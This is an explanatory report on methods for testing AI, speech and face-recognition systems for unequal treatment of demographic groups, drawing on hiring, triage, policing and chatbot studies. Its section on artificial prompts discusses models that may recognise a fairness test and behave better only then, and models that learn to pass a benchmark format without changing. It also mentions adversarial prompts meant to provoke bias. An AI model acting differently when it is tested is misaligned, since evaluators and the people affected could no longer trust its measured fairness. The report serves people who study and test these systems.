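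Results differ even among chat models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 of them the same 24,024 pairs of short invented profiles, matched to real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The models could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" 91% of the time but favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, so it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

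Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is their only older model, and it favoured minority applicants in the teaching study. The missing interview and summary probably don't explain the contradiction, because GPT-3.5 still favoured minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues left out either one. That leaves the occupation, the yes-or-no answer, the invented profiles and the model version as possible explanations. Gaebler's team used a version from January 2024, while Gao's team lists a release from May 2023. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to change them one at a time.

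In a paired test of mortgage lending, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang combined real loan data with invented races and credit scores. The large language models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

| Task | Systems tested | Required output | Who came out ahead |
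|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching applications | 11 chat models | Rating from 1 to 5, after a summary | Women and minority applicants, slightly |
| Entry-level jobs | GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | White names, by 2.12 points |
| Entry-level jobs | 13 later chat models | Yes or no | Black names by up to 3.01 points, or neither group |
| CV search | Embedding models | Closeness to a job description | White names, in 85% of comparisons |
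| Mortgages | Language models | Approval and interest rate | White applicants |

These results can all be correct, because each comes from a different combination of model, task and prompt. An employer therefore has to test its own tool, using its own prompt and the kind of applications it receives.

### Changing the voice

Some models take speech directly, so a tester can keep the words the same and change only the voice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did this with six English accents and used an AI judge to score the replies. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave Southern British speakers the most helpful replies and Eastern European speakers the least helpful, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the spread between accents was only 0.14 points. When the judge compared replies two at a time, those to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time and lost to every other accent. The replies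 differed far less in respectfulness than in helpfulness, with 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ending in ties.

The result also depended on how the judge compared the replies. When it picked the best and worst replies from a group, the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. The evidence of a gap is therefore weaker than the head-to-head results suggest.

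A voice generator can keep pitch and pace constant but may imitate an accent badly. Recorded speakers differ in age, microphone and manner as well as accent. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real speakers and repeated its accent test on a second collection. On its measure of how much the answers differed, accent mattered most when people asked for advice (an average score of 8.25) and least when the model reviewed a job candidate (1.97). Models that were more sensitive to accent in one collection tended to be more sensitive in the other (a rank correlation of 0.76). The second collection had only 24 speakers, but the agreement between the two is more convincing than either result alone.

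*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), by contrast, found that nine models were fairly robust to the speaker's demographic traits when answering spoken multiple-choice questions. The order of the options affected their answers much more. The open-ended tests may have found larger effects because multiple-choice questions give a model little opportunity to be less helpful to one speaker than to another.

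### Testing a team of models as a whole

Some AI systems contain several models that consult one another before reaching a decision. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) examined whether such discussion removes the individual models' bias in triage, the assessment of how urgently an emergency patient needs care. They took 120 cases from real emergency department records and wrote several versions of each, identical except for a single descriptor such as "Black" or "White".

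Each team consisted of five copies of the same model. The copies first rated the patient's urgency independently on a five-level scale. They then read other copies' answers and revised their own over two rounds, and a final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers varied which answers each copy could read. In one arrangement every copy read all the others' answers, and in another the copies formed a chain in which each read only the answer of the one before it. Five models and four arrangements made 20 teams, and each team ran three times.

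In 57 of the 60 runs, the team gave the Black patients more urgent ratings on average than the otherwise identical White patients. In the other three, the average difference was zero. The gap for each team was small, about 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 by one level. When the models worked alone, their ratings differed from the hospital records by 0.71 to 1.04 levels on average, which is a far larger problem for patients generally.

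The figure of 57 out of 60 also overstates the evidence. All the runs used the same 120 cases, so a few cases that happened to be prone to a shift could have influenced every run. Still, all five models leaned the same way before any discussion. When the race label changed a model's rating, the model rated the Black version as more urgent between 2.4 and 9 times as often as it did the White version, depending on the model.

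Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care uses up scarce emergency resources and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, although it may seem like an advantage or even a correction of past neglect. They also object to care that depends on who the patient is instead of what the patient needs.

Discussion did not remove the bias. Across the 20 teams, the average gap was 0.044 levels both before the copies consulted one another and after the final decision. Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified its gap, but they count an unchanged gap as amplified, and some of the increases were tiny, such as from 0.044 to 0.047. Their results are therefore better evidence that teams preserve a bias than that teams make it worse.

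Fixes at the end of the process also failed, because the copies' ratings already contained the difference. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every racial word from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels. Asking every copy to correct its own bias increased the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped an auditor either. In one rerun, the two versions of a patient received different triage decisions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

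Withholding race from every copy from the start, or averaging the decisions for the different versions of a patient, was simpler and reduced the gap to zero by design. The researchers also tried showing each copy a different version of the same patient. When all the copies could read one another's answers, the gap between the one that saw a Black patient and the one that saw a White patient shrank by 67% to 94%. When the copies worked in a chain, the gap grew for three of the five models.

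Testers should change the demographic signal where information enters the system and compare the final decisions. An auditor who reads only one version of each case may find every decision defensible, because the disparity appears only between versions. Testing a single model isn't enough either, and sometimes the intermediate steps matter. In one arrangement, a preference for ordering scans for men appeared during the discussion, although the final decisions showed no sex difference. That observation rests on only ten cases, but the preference would matter in a system that ordered scans before the discussion had finished.

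### Equal choices that are not equally firm

A model may choose the same candidate in both versions but be easier to talk out of one choice than the other. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, measures this. Each of its 300 scenarios has two candidates, such as two applicants for an engineering job or two patients who need the last dose of a scarce medicine. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger. The tester adds a persuasive statement, for example that a senior leader has recommended Candidate B, and checks whether the model changes its choice. A matched statement makes the same kind of case for the other candidate.

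In an invented example, a model choosing between a Black candidate and a White candidate always picks the stronger one, regardless of race. When a senior leader recommends the weaker candidate, the model switches to that candidate in 30 of 100 cases if the candidate is White, but in only 10 of 100 if the candidate is Black. An ordinary paired test, without the recommendation, would show no gap, while a test that includes it would show a gap of 20 percentage points.

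Ai2 tested models from several families, including Claude, GPT, Llama and its own Olmo. When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models behaved almost identically across equivalent versions. As the demographic signal became more explicit, from a suggestive name to a stated identity, the same argument became more or less effective depending on which group it favoured.

Some of the arguments are hard to match fairly across groups. One states that people from Candidate B's group have historically been overlooked, which is true of some groups and not of others. A model that takes the statement's truth into account will respond differently across groups even if it has no preference between them. The recommendation from a senior leader doesn't have this problem, so its results are easier to interpret. Ai2 says that its standard is equal treatment and that people with a different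 idea of fairness might want historical disadvantage to count.

This kind of gap matters most when people can argue with the system, as a recruiter might with an assistant that has just ranked candidates, and less when software processes forms without discussion.

### What a name signals

Names are the most common signal in these tests, but they isolate the trait being tested poorly. If the Black-sounding names on a researcher's list are also more common in poorer families, the test mixes the effect of race with that of class. Names can also suggest age, religion or whether someone grew up abroad.

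Using many names solves only part of the problem. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether particular names affected the ratings beyond the group they signalled, and found only small effects, so a few odd names can't explain their result. But if most of the 20 names for a group suggested the same social class, this check would not reveal it, because the class effect would look like a group effect.

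Many Black Americans have names that don't reveal their race, and a model that reacts to distinctive names may treat these people differently from invented applicants whose names were chosen to signal race as strongly as possible. The measured gap is best read as the response to a strong signal, which may be larger than the average effect on real applicants.

A tester can separate the effects of race and class by choosing names from richer and poorer families within each racial group. The tester can also run the test twice, once with names and once with race stated outright. If both versions produce a similar gap, class is a less likely explanation. *Bias in the Tails* treats its racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about anyone's identity.

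How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An applicant called Lakisha loses the interview whether the model reacted to her race or to her presumed class. But a company trying to fix the problem needs to know which it was, as does anyone who claims that the system discriminates by race.

### Artificial prompts and models that recognise a test

Many fairness tests use short, tidy questions that no customer or employer would ask. *HALF* (2025), an evaluation built around realistic uses, reports a clear gap between doing well on earlier benchmarks and being ready for deployment. *FLEX* (2025) adds hostile instructions designed to provoke biased answers, and its results suggest that ordinary tests may overstate how fair a model is. In the speech studies, too, the gaps were clearer in open-ended advice than in multiple-choice questions.

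However, realistic material does not always produce larger gaps. The teaching study used long, messy applications and found only modest gaps. Realism matters mainly because it makes the result apply to the decision at hand. Even a realistic test of a model leaves out the person who acts on its advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI with racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so a modest gap in the model's output could largely carry over to the final decision.

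A model might also recognise a fairness test and behave better than it normally would. Two equally qualified candidates with different stated races, shown side by side, look like a test. To avoid this, testers can submit each application separately under an ordinary name, so that the model never receives both versions together.

There is little direct evidence on whether models recognise fairness tests. The closest is in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026), which studied BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. A small version of the Qwen model initially scored 79.9%, and 99.0% after the researchers put one worked example in the prompt. Training the model on that example raised the score to 92.9%. Neither method made the model fairer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on a familiar format without changing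 its behaviour elsewhere, but it does not show that the model recognises the test.

Tests with explicit fairness instructions provide some indirect evidence about whether models hide bias when they recognise a test, since an open request to avoid discrimination might have a similar effect. In the teaching study, such a request changed GPT-3.5's gaps only modestly, and in the triage study, asking the models to correct themselves usually made matters worse. Those models therefore probably would not have hidden much bias if they had recognised a test. Newer models may be better at both noticing a test and adjusting their answers, so a tester should use natural cases with subtle signals and mix them with ordinary work.

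## Tests with real people from different groups

In a paired test, the researcher writes every word that the invented applicant or customer uses. Real people choose their own words, so one customer may start with the order number and another with how a lamp broke. They also differ in their accents, faces, patience and mistakes, and sometimes in the quality of their phone cameras. A researcher can include such differences in an edited prompt only after thinking of them.

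The drawback is that real testers differ in more than their group, so researchers can't tell what caused a gap like the one in the shopping-assistant study from the gap alone. Random assignment can't solve this, because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as age. They can, however, keep the test itself the same for every group.

### Recruiting testers and running the sessions

Testers should state their own group membership. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, recruited people for a face-recognition trial through agencies that supply film extras. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that some people described themselves differently from the agencies' records, and the laboratory used their own descriptions. Guessing from photographs would have been worse because it sorts people by the same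 visible features the software may be reacting to.

Quotas ensure that each group is large enough to compare. Black people make up about 4% of the British population in Mansfield's figures, so a random sample of 400 would include about 17. The laboratory recruited 111 Black testers and compared their results only with those of Asian and White testers, although 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity also took part.

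Everyone should get the same tasks in a random order, since people improve with practice and then tire. Sessions for different groups should also be spread over the same days. If a provider updates its model halfway through a two-week test and most of the older testers come in the second week, the effect of the update will look like an age gap. Researchers need to keep the system's version and settings the same throughout, or at least record them for every session.

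Testers should test the version in use, even if it is old. The NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's face-search program because the police used it. Cognitec was already at version 5.9 and claimed to have greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

All testers should be paid the same hourly rate. Paying per task would give less per hour to people the system serves badly, because their tasks would take longer. It would also encourage them to accept a poor answer and move on, which could change the result. HUMAINE, a large comparison of chatbots described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), paid £9 an hour through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies.

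Consent has to cover what the researchers record, who may see it and whether it can be reused. The NPL's volunteers agreed that police could use their images in later evaluations, which made several of the tests below possible. Police have also tested face recognition on people who never volunteered. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019 that searched for people who were actually wanted, according to the University of Birmingham's page *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. The page summarises Yeung and Li's *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025), which questions whether these were merely trials. Testing in real conditions can provide valuable evidence, but police may stop a passer-by whom the software wrongly matches.

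### When adjustment removes the disparity itself

Testers from different groups may also differ in education or in how much they have used AI. Researchers often adjust for these differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In this invented example, 100 people from each group try a bank's assistant.

| | Group A | Group B |
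|---|---|---|
| Testers who have used AI before | 80 | 40 |
| Success rate of experienced testers | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate of new users | 50% | 50% |
| Overall success rate | 74% | 62% |

The raw gap is 12 percentage points. Adjusting for experience reduces it to zero, because people with the same experience do equally well in both groups.

Zero is the right answer if the groups differ in experience only because of how the researcher recruited them. For example, the researcher may have found Group A at a technology fair, while the bank's real customers are equally experienced in both groups. Adjusting for experience then removes an error in the sample.

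But if the bank's customers differ in the same way as the testers, group B's customers will fail more often, and the adjusted figure will hide this. Their inexperience with AI systems may even result from the disparity, if some of them gave up on systems that kept misunderstanding them. Adjusting for education would also hide the failures of an assistant that works well only with graduates' prose, which is the same problem that informal writing raises in *Testing discrimination in practice*.

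Researchers can usually adjust safely for conditions that the test imposed, such as the day, the task or a borrowed device. For traits that people would bring to the system anyway, they should report both the raw gap, which measures how differently the system serves the groups, and the adjusted gap, which may help explain it. Weighting can correct a skewed panel without hiding a real difference. For example, if 60% of actual customers in Group B have used AI before, the group's expected success rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. Researchers should choose the adjustments before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards would let them pick the more convenient answer.

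### Volunteers in front of live police cameras

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two faces. In live use, it compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs and alerts the police when a score reaches a chosen threshold. It can fail to recognise someone on the list or raise a false alert for someone who isn't on it.

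Mansfield's trial measured both errors in NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 joined the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from the extras agencies, and the under-18s were police cadets. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times and had a badge scanned after each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

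The volunteers were not on the watchlist that the police were using that day. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the software twice. One run used a watchlist that included the volunteers' photographs, to count correct identifications. The other used a watchlist of about 178,000 police custody photographs, all of other people, so any alert for a volunteer was false. That list was far larger than a real one because false alerts are so rare that a normal list would have produced too few to compare.

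At its default threshold of 0.60, the software correctly identified volunteers on 89% of walks. The rate was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else. Mansfield judged this difference not statistically significant (*p* = 0.051) and considered the system equitable between ethnic groups. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial included only 60 Black women and the data are consistent with any gap from zero to about 14 points.

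False alerts depended on the threshold. At 0.60, seven volunteers triggered at least one false alert, too few to compare groups. At 0.56, the number rose to 33, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although White volunteers made almost half the walks. The difference between groups was statistically significant. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

The trial also shows why it matters which factors an analysis adjusts for. The software identified volunteers under about 20 on 84% of walks, significantly less often than older people. But the cadets had all come on the most crowded day, when taller people could block the camera's view of shorter ones. On that day the identification rate was 77% for people under 170 cm and 91% for taller people. It makes sense to adjust for the crowding, which was partly an accident of scheduling. But women are shorter on average,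 and if the camera misses more of them in a crowd for that reason, adjusting for height would hide a real difference in how well the system finds them.

Whether being missed is bad depends on who is on the list. It helps someone who is avoiding arrest and harms a missing child.

### How the threshold creates or removes a gap

Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of strangers' faces almost never exceed 0.75 in one group but sometimes reach 0.85 in another. With the same software, a threshold of 0.90 produces no false matches for either group, while a threshold of 0.80 produces them only for the second.

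The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found this pattern in the Cognitec program, which police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the program returns a list of possible matches. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the NPL reused the photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022. It searched a database of about 180,000 images, sometimes with the volunteer's own reference photograph in it and sometimes without.

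| Threshold | Correct matches: Asian | Correct matches: Black | Correct matches: White | False positives: Black women | False positives: Black men | False positives: White women | False positives: White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
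| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false positives differ greatly between Black women and everyone else in the table, while correct matches hardly differ. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates false positives but creates a gap in correct matches, because the program then finds 98% of Asian people and only 87% of Black people. With no threshold, the right photograph ranks first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so a test that counted only top matches would show no meaningful gap.

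The 9.9% figure is the share of searches for Black women who were not in the database that still returned at least one candidate. Officers check the candidates, so it is not the share of Black women whom police wrongly accuse. The person at risk is someone in the database who resembles the woman in the submitted picture, not the woman herself, and usually belongs to the same group as her.

The effect on the public also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be the top-ranked candidates in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted pictures followed national arrest figures. Black women would make up 9% of these candidates but account for only about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The real database is also much larger than the test database, which creates more chances of a false match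 at the same threshold. It holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The government asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of the technology, according to the official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had also bought a replacement algorithm, which it said had no statistically significant bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) evaluated the replacement on the same 2022 dataset. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data regulator,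 said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier.

Wilding and Boffey found that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased. The forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A test can show how each match threshold affects each group, but someone still has to decide how many leads to give up to avoid one false match.

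### Two studies of the same software in Essex

Essex Police uses live face recognition software from another company, Corsight, at a threshold of 55 out of 100. The results of two studies seemed to conflict on whether the software was fair.

In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran a field study in which 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) reports that the facial recognition system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups. The force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports a difference of about 10 in every 100 between Black and White participants.

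The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) instead replayed the 2022 video and found no statistically significant gap between ethnic groups at 55. The overall rate of correct identification in Cambridge's study comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

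| At a threshold of 55 | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Setting | Police vans in Chelmsford | Video from London and Cardiff |
| Correct identifications | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black minus White rate of correct identification | About 10 points | 3.2 points |

Both studies point in the same direction. The 3.2-point gap in the replayed video has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 7 points, but a gap of 10 points looks unlikely. Conditions in Chelmsford, where the software missed half the people it should have found, may explain some of the difference between the studies. The replayed video is also flawed, because more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the best results. The county's data ethics committee sensibly suggested bringing the two teams together to work out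 why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

Bland told Wilding and Booth that, in practice, an offender on the watchlist who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught if Black. This is a disparity even though those identifications are all correct.

The evidence on false alerts is thin. Jennings writes that the Cambridge study found no disparity in incorrect identifications. Wilding and Booth, however, quote the Cambridge report as saying that four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample, and that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, the probability of four or more out of six would be about 4%. For three or more it would be 17%, so the finding depends on a single person.

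In the replayed video, three volunteers triggered a total of seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. The laboratory calculated a rate for each person before averaging, so that ten walks by one woman would not count as walks by ten different women. At a threshold of 50, the difference between groups was statistically significant. With a watchlist of 180,000, the false-alert rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for White people.

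Essex Police reports that the Cambridge team suggested a threshold below 55. A lower threshold catches more people on the list. The force says it may also reduce the gap in correct identifications, but in the laboratory's figures the gap between Black and White volunteers was 3.2 points at both 55 and 40. The comparison of ethnic groups was statistically significant only at 40, because results varied less from person to person there. At 40, the false-alert rate for Black women also rose to 10.2%, compared with 0.2% for White women.

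The force stayed at 55 after taking advice from the police's chief scientific adviser. Essex Police says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that it stopped using the cameras after receiving the Cambridge results. Jennings dates a pause to 26 August 2025 and links it to three false alerts that month, at least one of which involved a poor-quality watchlist photograph. Corsight then changed the algorithm to reduce the gap in correct identifications, so the Cambridge figures describe the earlier software.

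The cameras returned in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That figure does not measure the gap that Cambridge found. When the system misses a wanted person in the street, nobody knows that the person was there. To measure such misses, researchers need testers whose presence they can confirm.

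### Recorded speakers

In speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate.

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers on short, identical phrases that speakers from both groups happened to say. This suggests that the disparity comes more from pronunciation and rhythm than from grammar or vocabulary.

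Those five systems are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date. The design still works, because researchers can play the same recordings to every new system. Veliche, Huang and colleagues built a newer collection for this purpose in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024). They paid 593 people in the United States to record themselves giving commands and describe their own demographic groups.

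Recorded commands, such as a request to play a song, are short and predictable, while people telling a story in a recorded interview run words together and change direction mid-sentence. A system could transcribe two groups' commands almost equally well and still transcribe one group much worse in a doctor's consultation. Recordings also don't show how speakers would respond to transcription errors. They might slow down, repeat the sentence or give up.

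### Panels that talk to chatbots

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes how researchers used HUMAINE to compare 28 models through conversations with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. They set quotas for 22 demographic categories based on country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and found that people's preferences differed most by age.

A group may rate a model lower without being served worse by it. If people over 55 rank a model lower than younger people do, it may misunderstand them more often, or they may dislike its chatty tone. To find out whether the model serves older people worse, researchers would need to give testers tasks with checkable outcomes, then count the failures and measure the time people spent. The difference in preference still matters, because a company that picks the model with the highest average rating may be choosing the favourite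 of its largest group of customers.

The 22 categories are single attributes, such as Black people in Britain or Americans aged 18 to 34. The quotas therefore don't set numbers for combinations such as Black Britons over 55, though a panel of this size will include some of them. The data for each pair of models is also limited. Twenty-eight models make 378 possible pairs, so if 3,000 people in a category each compared one pair, each pair would get about eight comparisons. A statistical model can combine these into a ranking, but only by assuming that the results for different pairs are consistent with one another.

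HUMAINE adds new models as they appear, so its testers don't all choose from the same set. Comparisons between groups are therefore safest when they cover the same models over the same period.

### Asking people to look for bias against their own group

Some harms are hard to specify in advance. A researcher in California may not recognise an insulting assumption about a Vietnamese region or an Indian caste, and so would not write a test case for it. One remedy is to recruit people who know the culture and ask them to provoke answers that make such assumptions.

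*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes a test that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024. Participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. A model that has learned to avoid a stereotype in English may still repeat it in another language, where testers who write only in English would miss it.

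Google DeepMind's *STAR* method (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gives testers more structure. Each tester receives instructions on which rule to try to make the model break and which demographic group to target, so that testers don't all attack the same few topics. People from the targeted group then help judge the conversations, because outsiders may see the offence differently.

These exercises find problems but don't measure gaps between groups. If testers from one country provoke 40 biased answers and testers from another provoke 20, the first group may have been more skilful or had more time. A successful attack is more useful as a starting point for a paired test, because researchers can turn it into a set of ordinary questions.

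The work can harm testers, who may spend hours trying to get an AI system to insult their own religion or family. Before testers agree to take part, recruiters should tell them what they may read, and should let them skip a topic or stop without losing pay. Short sessions and access to support also help. Without such protection, the people with the most reason to avoid the abuse will leave, and the test will lose the knowledge they were recruited for.

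### The limits of paid testers

Testing chatbots with real people is relatively inexpensive. At £9 an hour, 500 conversations of 15 minutes cost £1,125 in pay for each group, before the recruitment company's fee. Physical trials are much more expensive, since the NPL needed about 400 people, two cities and five days of police deployments. Reusing the results spreads that cost over later tests, but those tests then all depend on the same few hundred people, and one unusual face among them can affect every test.

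Paid panels also differ from the public. People who sign up for online studies are comfortable with computers and used to following instructions, so the customers who struggle most with an assistant may be missing from every group. Quotas on age or ethnicity can't fix this, because a 70-year-old on a research panel may be unlike most 70-year-olds.

Balanced panels also distort overall averages. With the Corsight software at a threshold of 50, false alerts occurred on 0.52% of the volunteers' walks. Weighting the three ethnic groups by their share of the population of England and Wales lowers this to about 0.09%, because White volunteers had no false alerts. The unweighted figure would exaggerate the risk to the average passer-by, while the weighted figure would hide the 1.71% rate among Black volunteers.

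Testers may behave differently because they know that someone is watching. The NPL told its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras, though many pedestrians do. If young people do this more than others, the trial underestimated how often the software misses them. Someone who speaks a dialect at home may switch to more standard English for a researcher, and a person paid by the hour has little reason to give up on an assistant that keeps misunderstanding them. Both would make a gap look smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by letting people work at home on their own devices, and by telling them the general purpose of the test beforehand but the expected result only afterwards. They can also let testers quit a task whenever a real customer would, without losing pay, and count the task as a failure.

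## Can an AI play the user?

A language model can take the paid tester's place. Its prompt describes a customer and what the customer wants, and the model writes the customer's side of the conversation. Benchmarks such as τ-Bench already use simulated customers, mainly to save time and money. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, took almost eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses from people in Britain. They replaced 98 participants when the chatbots failed to respond and excluded 493 who did not finish. A computer can run thousands of simulated conversations in a day and restart any that fail.

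Simulated users have other advantages. A researcher can test two agents with a simulated customer that has the same instructions each time and carries nothing over from the first conversation. The researcher can also simulate as many people from a small demographic group as the test needs. No one is harmed if a simulated patient follows dangerous advice or an assistant insults a simulated user's religion.

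In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to test search engines. They had GPT-4 rewrite 129 search queries as different kinds of user might have typed them, including a child, an older person and a non-native English speaker, and ran the rewritten queries through 15 search systems. The simulated child got the worst results, which the researchers think is most likely because the prompt told GPT-4 to misspell words as a child might. The test therefore measures how well search systems handle misspellings and is weak evidence of how well they serve real children. Native English speakers judged whether the queries suited each profile, so a query that matched their idea of a non-native speaker could pass even if few non-native speakers write that way.

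### When errors cancel

A disparity test can measure the gap between groups correctly even if simulated users don't match real ones exactly. Suppose an agent succeeds with 50% of real users in Group A and 40% in Group B. If both figures are ten points higher with simulated users, the test still finds the right gap, but if only Group B's figure is ten points higher, the test finds no gap.

gap with simulated users = gap with real users + (error for Group A − error for Group B)

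The simulation's error is the success rate with simulated users minus the rate with real ones. A disparity test with simulated users is accurate only if this error is about the same for every group. To check this, someone has to give the same tasks to real people from each group.

### A simulated shopper and real ones

Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison in the shopping study. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs with a simulated customer succeeded. About 40 people per group then each did two harder and two easier tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. Each American group combined a dialect with an age band, while the participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

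The researchers summarised the mismatch between simulated and real customers as a calibration error.

calibration error = sum over the six levels of *w* × |*h* − *s*|

At each level, *h* is the success rate with human users, *s* is the success rate with simulated users and *w* is the share of the human conversations held at that level. Taking the absolute difference stops an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another. On the hardest tasks, for example, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with Americans. Across all six levels, the calibration error for Americans was 15.1 points.

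| Age | Success: Standard American English | Success: African American Vernacular English | Gap in points | Calibration error: Standard | Calibration error: African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The gap in success between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They estimated that speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success overall and about 3.5 times the odds among people over 55, but the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The 19-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 31 points.

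The simulated customer had no dialect, age or country, so its success rate was the same whichever group it represented. It averaged 50% on the 18 tasks because of how the researchers had chosen them. That figure was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with the simulated customer alone would have produced a reasonable overall score and shown no gap between the groups.

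That mismatch in the averages also explains much of the difference in calibration error. If the simulated average is 10.6 points too high for a group, the group's calibration error must be at least 10.6 points. The two columns of calibration errors are therefore not entirely independent of the gap in success as evidence of a problem.

Even a perfect simulation would show some calibration error. With 40 people in a group, each difficulty level has only about 27 conversations, so chance alone would produce an error of around 7 points. The way the researchers chose the tasks adds more error. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Neither problem explains why the error was so much larger for one dialect than the other, since each affects both groups.

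Success rates were 46.2% for Indian participants, 43.5% for Kenyans and 43.7% for Nigerians, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per country, the study could reliably detect only gaps of around 16 points or more, so it doesn't show that the agent works equally well for users from all three. The countries' calibration errors (18.9, 15.6 and 17.6) are also too close to rank.

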